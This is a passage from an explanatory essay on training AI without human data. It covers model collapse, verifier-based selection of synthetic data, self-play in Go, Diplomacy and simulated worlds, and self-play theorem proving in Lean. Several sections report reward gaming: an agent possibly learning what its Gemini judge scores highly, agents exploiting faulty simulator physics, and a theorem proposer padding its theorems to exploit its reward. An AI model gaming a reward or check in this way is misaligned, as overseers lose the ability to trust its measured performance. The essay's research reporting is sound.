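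For their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) The model then continued each 64-token passage for another 64 tokens, and this output became the next generation's training data. When later generations were trained without real text, they still learned some of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When 10% of the real data was kept, the loss was minor. Given a passage about medieval churches, the original model continued with more church architecture, while the fifth generation described something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages. The experiment may have exaggerated the loss of rare text, because the models generated their output with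 beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each generation's output replaces the earlier data. On the web, new text joins the old. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on everything so far. Replacing the data made the loss rise with each generation. When the data accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. This wasn't only because the accumulated set was larger, since models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly. (The "real" stories in this experiment were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

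In linear models, the simplest case mathematically, replacing the training data with model output at every step adds the same amount to the squared error each time, so the error grows in proportion to the number of steps. If each new batch is instead added to the earlier data, the batch at step i makes up only 1/i of the total and adds to the squared error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded. Accumulating data worked less well for an image generator trained on photographs of faces, which still got worse, though much more slowly, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

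Keeping the real data in the training set slows or prevents decay, but it doesn't make the synthetic data useful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on real data plus accumulating synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone.

### Selecting the output

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tested selection as an alternative to avoiding synthetic data altogether, which they described as the prevailing advice. In one experiment, a model learned to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that characterise how a matrix stretches space) from 200,000 examples. It was within 1% of the right answer on 20% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was within 1% on 60% of problems, but the model couldn't recognise the good ones, as the candidate it rated most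 probable was no better than its ordinary answer.

Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the first model's answers. With 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, the new model was worse than the old one. With only answers that a perfect verifier had accepted, accuracy nearly doubled. They also let varying shares of the wrong answers through at random. At the largest data size, the new model began to beat the old one once the verifier rejected a little under half of the wrong answers, when only about a third of the training set was right.

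This is more forgiving than their theory, which covers a simple yes-or-no classification task with unlimited data. There the new model is perfect if the solver's error rate is below

p* = 1/(1 + b/a),

and always wrong if it is above. At exactly p*, half of the kept answers are wrong. With a = 1 and b = 0.01 the limit is an error rate of 99.0%, so the hard problems in the example above lie almost exactly on it. Eigenvalues may be more forgiving because wrong numbers can miss in many directions and partly cancel out, whereas a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

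A model that writes better isn't necessarily a better verifier. In a second experiment, Meta's Llama-2 wrote summaries of news articles. Its successor, Llama-3, wrote better summaries, but using it to select from Llama-2's summaries worked about as well as selecting at random. Llama-2's own selections worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tended to choose examples that were easy to learn from, and it also had many articles to choose from that weren't in its original training set.

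Choosing the synthetic summaries closest to human-written ones worked best. A model trained on the best eighth beat one trained on every human summary in the dataset. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites this result among the evidence that a verified subset of synthetic data can beat the full human-written dataset. The result is weak evidence that a model could do without human text, because the selection depended on the human summaries.

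### Where repeated selection leads

A verifier that helps in the first round may do harm later. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed the full cycle for linear regression, where the model has to estimate a set of unknown numbers. Their verifier has its own estimate, θ_c, and accepts data points that roughly agree with it. If θ_k is the model's estimate after k rounds, then

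E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + noise,

with ρ less than 1. The noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, so the model ends up at the verifier's estimate, whether or not that is the truth. A stricter verifier only gets it there sooner.

A verifier that helps a weak model can damage a strong one. Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 9. A model that starts at 4 improves until it reaches 9, and its error falls from 6 to 1. A model that starts at 9.5 also moves to 9, and its error doubles. A model that starts at 12 improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse as it moves on to 9.

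Yi and colleagues saw similar patterns in practice when they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own images, each time keeping the 10% that a second network, the verifier, judged most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the best result was 21.2, against 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without selection made the images much worse. But the verifier had been trained on the 60,000 real images, so most of the improvement probably came from them through its judgements. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and with weak ones the generator stopped improving early or got worse. Even the best verifier tended to reject the kinds of digit that the generator drew poorly, which reduced variety.

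Improvement requires a solver that succeeds at least occasionally and a verifier that is more accurate than the solver on the same problems. The verifier must not make systematic errors that the solver can learn to exploit, and the selected outputs must stay varied enough for the next round of training. A verifier that applies exact rules, such as a proof checker, comes closest to being unbiased, while a learned verifier can improve the solver only up to the limits of its own accuracy. Without a verifier, keeping the original data in the training set can limit the damage from training on the model's own output, but it gives the solver no signal for improving.

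Silver and Sutton see a limit in any fixed source of problems, and even a perfect verifier doesn't remove it. Once the solver gets every attempt at a problem right, the kept attempts no longer differ from its ordinary output (the divergence is log₂(1/1) = 0), so further rounds on that problem change nothing.

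## Self-play in games and simulated worlds

A program can keep learning a two-player game by playing against itself, from its first random moves to expert level. Even when both players move at random, one of them wins, so the first game already produces a reward to learn from. However strong the program gets, it wins about half of its games against a copy of itself, so the results never become predictable.

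### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) introduced a successor that began with random weights and trained without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives the details.

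AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes the board position and produces a probability for each move, along with a value v, between −1 and 1, that estimates who will win. The search then explores 1,600 continuations before each move. At every position along the way, it follows the move with the highest

Q + c·P·√(ΣN)/(1 + N).

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves that the network rates as likely, and it shrinks as the search tries them. So the search starts with the moves the network rates as most likely and shifts towards those with a high Q.

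Suppose the network gives a capture a 60% probability and a quieter move 10%. The search finds that the capture loses a bigger group of stones a few turns later, so it spends only 400 of its 1,600 tries on the capture and 1,000 on the quieter move. The program turns these counts into probabilities, 25% and 62.5%, and picks its move from them. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then determine the winner, and each position gets a result z, which is 1 if the player whose turn it was won the game and −1 otherwise.

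Finally, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where p is the network's probability for a move and π is the search's. (The full formula adds a small penalty on large weights.) The first term makes the network better at predicting winners. The second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, so the quiet move rises from 10% towards 62.5%. The next search then starts from better guesses. This is expert iteration with the tree search as the expert, and the result of the game corrects the network's values when they are wrong.

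After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. It was used to generate self-play games only if it won more than 55% of these matches. The program also added some randomness to the search and to the first 30 moves of each self-play game, so that the games would cover a variety of positions.

### What the results say about human games

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, by 89–11.

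During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations nobody had known. It learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about "ladders", a chase that can run right across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later.

The newer program also had a better network, so the 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the human games. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, one change added over 600 rating points and another added about 600 more. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should win 75% of the time.

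For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better than the self-taught one at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the outcomes of their games, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught player also beat Master, which used the same kind of network and learning method but started from human games. Master also kept some hand-designed inputs, however, so human games may not explain all of the difference.

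AlphaGo Zero had some help from its programmers, who gave it the rules of Go, a way of scoring finished games, a network designed to fit the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. The rules matter most because they amount to a perfect simulator. The program could use them to work out the exact consequences of any move, millions of times, using only computing power.

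DeepMind then loosened these conditions. AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, without exploiting the board's symmetry. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading program whose evaluation of positions people had tuned by hand, it won 155 games and lost 6. MuZero searched without access to the rules, using a learned model that predicted the rewards, values and good moves that would follow from an action. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set records on a collection of Atari video games. But MuZero still had to play the real games to get its training data, so somebody had to supply a working copy of each one.

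### When playing oneself is enough

Go, chess and shogi are two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, with u(x, y) as the first player's average payoff when the players use strategies x and y,

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

This is the minimax theorem, which means that each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. In a game that treats both players alike, a player using that strategy at least breaks even on average. If self-play reaches an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own, then both strategies carry this guarantee, even against opponents the program has never played.

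Self-play doesn't always reach an equilibrium. If a rock-paper-scissors program always chooses rock, a successor trained to beat it will always choose paper, the next scissors, and the third rock again. Each successor wins every game against the version before it, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, but the third plays exactly like the original. At the equilibrium, a player chooses each move a third of the time, and none of these versions gets closer to that.

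One remedy is to train against the whole history of past play, which game theorists call *fictitious play*. If the history contains one rock and three papers, the best reply is scissors. Scissors remains the best reply until the history contains six of them, when rock becomes better. Runs of the same move get longer, but the history grows faster, and each move's share of it approaches a third. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) adapts both procedures, repeated best replies and fictitious play, to a much larger game.

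Silver and colleagues expected AlphaGo Zero to show the cycling or forgetting seen in earlier research, but it improved smoothly. Part of the reason may be that Go players take turns and can see the whole board, so every position has a best move that remains best even if the opponent knows it is coming. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a predictable player loses.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

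A program can be far from equilibrium and still beat every human who plays it in the ordinary way. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to defeat KataGo, a strong open-source program that had learned by self-play. The opponent trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it could learn to exploit that copy's mistakes without becoming good at Go.

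The opponent exploits a serious weakness in KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring, and KataGo does not detect the threat in time. More computation did not reliably help, as the attack could still beat KataGo when the program searched up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs.

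KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from these attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports what happened when researchers then retrained the attacker:

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after further training on attacks | 65,536 | 56% |

The second attacker used a bigger, oblong ring. Both win rates were lower than those Wang and colleagues had achieved against the undefended program, so the extra training helped. But it didn't teach KataGo to handle rings in general. Humans can easily play these positions correctly.

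A likely explanation is that KataGo's copies rarely built such rings in self-play, and when they did, neither side knew how to take advantage. More games between the same two players don't correct a blind spot they share, just as repeated checks don't catch an error that a verifier makes every time. Scoring by the rules of Go always gives the right winner, but it provides feedback only on the games that the copies play.

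### Diplomacy and human conventions

With more than two players, a program that has learned a perfect equilibrium may still do badly with players it has not trained with. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria. A driver who had practised only with copies of herself might learn either one, and would do badly in a country that used the other.

Diplomacy is a board game with this problem. Seven players compete for control of a majority of the 34 "supply centres" on a map. They all move at the same time, and they benefit from coordinating their moves with one another. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from the moves. Most successful programs learned by imitating people, using a collection of around 150,000 human games.

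In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA without any human games. It became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. For the full game, they tested it against programs that had learned from human games, as stand-ins for people. One of those programs lost by a wide margin when it played against six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA did no better than average against six of those programs.

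DORA had learned a way of playing that works among players who share it but differs radically from how humans play. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play from scratch may not be enough for superhuman play in Diplomacy. They note that it was enough in six-player poker, so self-play doesn't always fall short when there are many players. The need to coordinate probably matters more than the number of players.

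Later programs kept self-play but tied it to human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that penalises a strategy π for straying from a model τ of how people play. In effect, it maximises

average payoff − λ·KL(π‖τ).

When λ is zero, the program simply plays to win, and when λ is very large, it imitates human play. At intermediate values, the method predicted human moves at least as accurately as pure imitation and played much better. From the human games, the program learns which of many workable conventions people follow. It can't learn this from more self-play, because the rules don't determine which conventions people choose.

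### Agents that meet new tasks

AlphaGo Zero learned only one game, but DeepMind built XLand to train agents for tasks they had never seen. XLand is a program that generates small three-dimensional worlds and games within them, such as bringing a yellow sphere to a purple cube or staying out of an opponent's sight. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind's researchers trained agents from scratch on about 3.4 million such tasks. The training procedure kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current level.

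The agents earned at least some reward on nearly all the new tasks from the same generator, and could take part in simple forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having trained on them. But earning some reward is an easy standard to meet, and the new tasks used the same objects, physics and way of stating goals as the training tasks.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA, an agent for a larger version of XLand with hidden rules. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touch, and the agent has to discover this by trying. AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, while its weights stay fixed. On new hand-designed tasks, it improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players. So training from scratch can produce a general skill, in this case learning by experiment. However, AdA has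 shown this skill only inside a simulator written by DeepMind's programmers.

DeepMind used human data again in its next step towards breadth. *SIMA 2* (2025) presents an agent that plays commercial video games as a person would, by looking at the screen and using the keyboard and mouse. The agent starts from Gemini, Google's language model, and most of its gameplay data comes from human players. For some of this data, one person gave instructions while another played. The SIMA team then trained the agent with RL on tasks that also came mostly from people. Programs checked whether it had succeeded, often by reading text on the game's screen.

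The team tested SIMA 2 on two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. It beat its predecessor by over 10% in both. In Minecraft, it succeeded at least sometimes in 26 of 50 types of task, while its predecessor did so in two. On their first attempt, people new to the games completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. These figures suggest that the tasks are hard, but the team warns against comparing them directly with the agent's, because people failed mostly by running out of time, while the agent failed by exploring badly.

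SIMA 2 needed both Gemini's pretraining and the gameplay training. Its predecessor, which had learned language from gameplay annotations alone, struggled even to recognise a campfire in a game with different graphics. Gemini models without the gameplay training succeeded at only 3% to 7% of tasks in the games SIMA 2 trained on. The web is full of material about Minecraft, so some of the agent's success there probably comes from pretraining. ASKA is a better test of unfamiliar situations because it only came out in 2024. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the games researcher Julian Togelius called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system to play many games had not succeeded.

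The SIMA team also trained the agent in ASKA without new human demonstrations. One Gemini model suggested tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model watched the video and gave a score from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. In a simpler version with a fixed list of tasks, its scores rose over successive rounds until they passed 50, the threshold for success, on the whole set. Some ended higher than human players' scores. But the same kind of scoring supplied the training signal, so part of the gain could come from learning what earns high scores from Gemini. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions so that the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of examples, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

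*SIMA 2* describes its agent as learning new skills "from scratch", but the agent starts with what it has already learned from human text and human play.

### Simulators that learn

Every system so far needed a programmed simulator. A learned world model might remove that requirement. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presents a DeepMind model that turns a text description into a world an agent can move through in real time. It generates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the agent's actions, without programmed geometry. SIMA 2 could find its way to landmarks in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, although it had trained only in video games and research simulators. The SIMA team showed this with examples and did not measure a success rate.

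Genie 3's worlds stay consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. Agents can take only a narrow range of actions, and the model has trouble simulating several independent agents in the same world. This last limitation is a problem for self-play, which depends on other players.

In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a world model on 27 October 2026 with sound, better physics and more natural human movement than its predecessor. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports an experiment in which a Gemini model broke a robot's task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. DeepMind also says that such worlds could train agents like SIMA,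 though this is still only a prospect. The article notes that two minutes is short for a long training run.

Accuracy may be a bigger obstacle than length. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* notes that objects can change abruptly or vanish, and that an agent trained on faulty physics may get very good at problems that don't exist outside the simulation. RL makes this worse because it strengthens any behavior that earns a reward. If a generated fence occasionally lets an agent walk through it, an agent rewarded for speed will learn to walk into fences. The rules of Go can't have this kind of error. A learned simulator also depends on its training data for how the world behaves, so in that respect it resembles a model trained on text.

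### What Ineffable Intelligence has disclosed

Silver's company is betting that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero can work far beyond games. The Decoder reports that he registered Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025, aiming to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge on its own. *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* links the company's approach to Silver's essay with Sutton, but according to the headline, the company will do without large language models. If so, its plan is more radical than the essay, which treated today's models as a foundation.

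In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to provide its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it named six "cofounders", whom Kahn describes as veterans of Google DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the venture firm Flying Fish.

These announcements concern money, staff and hardware. Ineffable does not appear to have published a trained agent or any test results, and it has yet to show what environment its agents will practise in. For Go, programmers could write an exact simulator, and the rules determine who wins. A system that is supposed to discover all knowledge needs some equivalent of both the simulator and the rules for winning. The researchers' record with games is good evidence that they can train an agent in a suitable environment, but much weaker evidence that they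 can build an environment broad enough for that goal.

### Which uses of human text these systems avoid

AlphaGo Zero, DORA and the XLand agents avoid all four uses of human text. They start with random behaviour, their tasks come from self-play or a generator, the rules or a program score the outcome, and they learn everything by acting. But they can learn only from what their simulators contain, so AlphaGo Zero can't explain a move in words, and DORA hasn't learned what human players expect.

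SIMA 2 handles more varied and less familiar situations. It gets its knowledge from human text and its starting policy from both human text and recorded human play. In its self-improvement experiments, Gemini sets the tasks and judges the attempts instead of people, but it learned from human text what a sensible task looks like and what counts as finishing one.

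## Formal proofs as training data

A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check each step. The checker can determine whether a proof is correct as exactly as the rules of Go determine who won a game, so researchers have applied AlphaZero's methods to theorem proving. But unlike Go, where every game starts from the same empty board, theorem proving requires someone to choose which theorem to prove.

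### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. This theorem and its proof take two lines:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states the theorem. P and Q are any two statements, ∧ means "and", and h is a proof of "P and Q". The theorem is that "Q and P" follows. The second line proves it by taking the second half of h, which proves Q, and the first half, which proves P, and pairing them in that order. If the line began with h.1, Lean would reject it, because that position requires a proof of Q.

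Longer proofs usually consist of *tactics*, commands that each simplify or split up the remaining goal. The tactics build an object like the one in the second line, and a core program called the kernel checks that object. A badly written tactic can waste time, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof. However, a proof that Lean accepts may still contain a gap filled with the placeholder "sorry" or rely on an extra axiom. Developers can catch both by checking which axioms the finished proof uses.

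This accuracy matters because correct proofs of hard theorems are rare. In one experiment in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), which used a similar checker called Isabelle, a model made 2.5 million attempts at theorems it had not yet proved, and 131 were correct. A verifier that accepted just 0.1% of the wrong attempts would have let in about 2,500 of them, and only 5% of the resulting training set would have been correct. When a proof checker makes an error, it is almost always by rejecting a valid proof, for example because it ran out of time.

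Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so the claim that n − 1 + 1 = n is false when n is 0. Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved statements from LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problems translated from ordinary mathematical language. Sixteen were accurate translations, but only seven of the 20 were provable, partly because some of the original problems left out an assumption. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a model can earn full reward for a worthless proof.

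Lean also can't show whether a theorem is worth proving, since it applies the same check to a proof that 2 + 1 = 3 as to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience, began with human proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the full account of the system, shows that it also relied on much other human material.

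AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters. Given the current goals of a proof, it suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. DeepMind first pretrained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, with roughly 50 passes over the data, and then trained it to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs.

RL needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and DeepMind used these to start training a version of Gemini as a translator. It turned about a million human-written problems into 80 million Lean statements, producing several versions of each. On a test of 50 Olympiad problems, 60% of its first translations were correct. If a mistranslation made a statement false, AlphaProof could still learn from it, because it tried to disprove statements as well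 as prove them.

In the main training phase, a tree search tried out tactics in Lean, and the network learned from the proofs and disproofs it found. Each tactic carried a one-point penalty, which favoured short proofs. The search differed from AlphaZero's in two ways. First, there are endless possible tactics, unlike legal moves in Go, so the search sampled tactics from the network and sampled more in promising positions. Second, a tactic may split a goal such as "P and Q" into two. Since the proof needs both, the search concentrated on whichever looked harder.

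The training system favoured problems that AlphaProof could solve only some of the time, and it allowed more search after failures. AlphaProof's success rate on problems outside the training set rose far above that of the network trained only to imitate human proofs. So AlphaProof could learn from its own proofs once Lean had checked them.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained again after seeing the question. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. If the problem were to prove a claim about all whole numbers, for instance, a variant might cover only the even ones. A copy of AlphaProof then practised on these variants while continuing to attempt the original problem.

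Hubert and colleagues measured how the results improved with more computing, using 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 189 from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
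| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The result in the last row took a great deal of compute. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 Olympiad problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 that DeepMind used for the main RL phase. Translating the training problems took another 100,000.

DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the organisers of the 2024 Olympiad released the problems, and experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini suggested 500 candidates for each and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, including the hardest of the competition, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Each proof took two to three days, whereas contestants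 get two sessions of four and a half hours. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, AlphaProof scored 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

### AlphaGeometry

The original AlphaGeometry learned without human problems or proofs. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) explains that AlphaGeometry's developers generated hundreds of millions of problems with solutions from the axioms of geometry, using a hand-built solver that works out what follows from a set of assumptions. Given a triangle with two equal sides, such a solver can derive that two of its angles are equal. The assumptions and the conclusion form a problem, and the derivation is its solution.

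This approach gives the model a proof for every training theorem, so it never has to find its first proof by luck. But the approach depends on a solver built for one branch of mathematics. For number theory or algebra in general, no program can simply list all the consequences of the axioms and pick out useful ones, so a general system needs another source of theorems.

### Why choosing theorems is hard

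Self-play on a fixed list of theorems soon stops helping. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the example of a prover that practises on 100 known theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Versions of the prover can compete over the 100 theorems, but once a version can prove them all, the competition produces no more training signal. Small improvements don't bring any version noticeably closer to proving Goldbach's conjecture. The paper suggests combining proving with conjecturing, which means proposing new theorems to prove.

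In language-model self-play, a *proposer* sets problems and a *solver* attempts them. A good proposer would supply theorems just beyond the solver's current ability. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty alone doesn't achieve this, because the easiest way to make a theorem harder is often to make it longer and messier.

### Minimo

Poesia and colleagues built Minimo, a system that starts with random weights and the axioms of one area of mathematics. They tested it separately on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. An untrained model would write gibberish, so a program restricts it to symbols that can continue a valid statement. The same model then guides a tree search for a proof of that statement.

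Minimo measures a theorem's difficulty by how improbable the steps of its proof are under the current model. It labels the hardest 10% of proved theorems "hard" and the easiest 50% "trivial", then trains the proposer to write statements that match a given label. In the next round, it prompts the proposer with the "hard" label. These labels replace a numerical reward, and the standard for "hard" rises as the solver improves.

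At first, the solver proved only 10% to 20% of the conjectures, but Minimo also extracts training data from failed searches. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 can't succeed, but it may derive 2 + 1 = 3, which Minimo records as a proved theorem and trains on. Without this step, the proposer drifted towards easy theorems.

After five rounds of 200 conjectures, the average proof in group theory had grown from 2.67 steps to 5 and the longest from 4 to 9. Minimo also got better at proving theorems it had not trained on, which came from a logic textbook and an online game that teaches Lean. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable.

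Gains were already shrinking in the last rounds, and the new theorems were not very interesting. An early conjecture in group theory was e = e, where e is the identity element, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

It is harder mainly because it contains more pointless multiplications by e. Minimo can't store a theorem and use it in a later proof, whereas mathematicians build on earlier results. Proofs that start from the axioms every time can be exponentially longer, and soon become too long for the search to find.

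### The Self-play Theorem Prover

Dong and Ma started from a pretrained model instead. In their main experiment, they trained a theorem prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek as both proposer and solver. The proposer takes a theorem with its proof and writes a related theorem. For example, given 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it produced 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ.

The solver attempts each new theorem 32 times, and the proposer trains only on theorems that the solver proved at least once but in at most a quarter of its attempts. To discourage artificial difficulty, Dong and Ma remove the 20% of these theorems whose proofs are shortest relative to their statements. They also give more weight to theorems that resemble the unproved problems in LeanWorkbook, so that the proposer doesn't settle on a single topic.

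Over 48 rounds, the system generated 3.6 million theorems and 241 million attempted proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with a previous best of 13.2%. The previous best came from a different model, but the system also improved faster than ordinary expert iteration on the same problems, probably because it received denser feedback. In the Isabelle experiment, the solver proved at least 47% of the generated theorems, while almost all of its attempts at the remaining human-written problems failed.

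On a harder test of 644 Putnam problems, it solved only 8, against a previous best of 6. Dong and Ma estimate that between 38.7% and 68.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook are provable, so even on the lowest estimate the prover missed about a quarter of the provable ones.

### Self-guided self-play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that such systems level off because the proposer learns to exploit its reward. They added a third role, the Guide, which scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. All three roles began as the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover.

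They chose 3,323 target theorems from a collection by Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, who had used language models to translate human-written problems into 1.64 million Lean statements. In each round, the solver attempts every target eight times. For each target that it has never solved, the proposer writes a simpler related theorem, which the solver also attempts eight times. With s as the share of successful attempts and G as the Guide's score, scaled from 0 to 1, the proposer earns

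(1 − s) × G.

If the solver proves a theorem once in eight attempts and the Guide scores it at 0.8, the reward is (1 − 1/8) × 0.8 = 0.7. The reward is zero if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch.

Without the Guide, over 80% of the proposer's theorems ended in a chain of alternatives, "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the targets. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These theorems gave the solver more to train on but didn't help it prove more targets. With the Guide, the theorems stayed similar to the targets in length and form.

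Yet the Guide only modestly increased the number of targets solved. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved at least once and extrapolated it to unlimited compute. The curve levelled off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1%. Both versions clearly beat plain RL, whose limit was about 7% lower than the full method's. But a proposer that had no Guide and saw no target theorems did no better than plain RL. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from showing the proposer the unsolved targets, which people originally wrote.

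Training the proposer helped too. When the proposer's weights stayed fixed, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it was given and ran out of useful practice. This supports Silver and Sutton's claim that a fixed source of synthetic data falls behind the learner. AlphaProof's training on variants has the same weakness, because a fixed Gemini model proposes them. The solver can also stall self-play. With a different RL method, its attempts at each theorem became almost identical, so they nearly always all succeeded or all failed, which left the proposer hardly any reward to learn from.

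After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than a DeepSeek prover with 671 billion parameters. But the smaller model had trained on these theorems and made roughly 1,600 attempts at each, while the larger one had four, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model had become better at proving theorems in general. According to the curve, about a third of the targets would remain unsolved, though translation errors may have made some of these unprovable.

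Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to need a Guide that keeps learning. *CompassPlay* (2026) tests a different reward on the same targets. The proposer's reward is higher if training on its theorem would change the solver's weights in the same direction as training on a verified proof of the theorem the proposer started from. The reward therefore depends on what the solver could learn from a problem, not only on how difficult it is.

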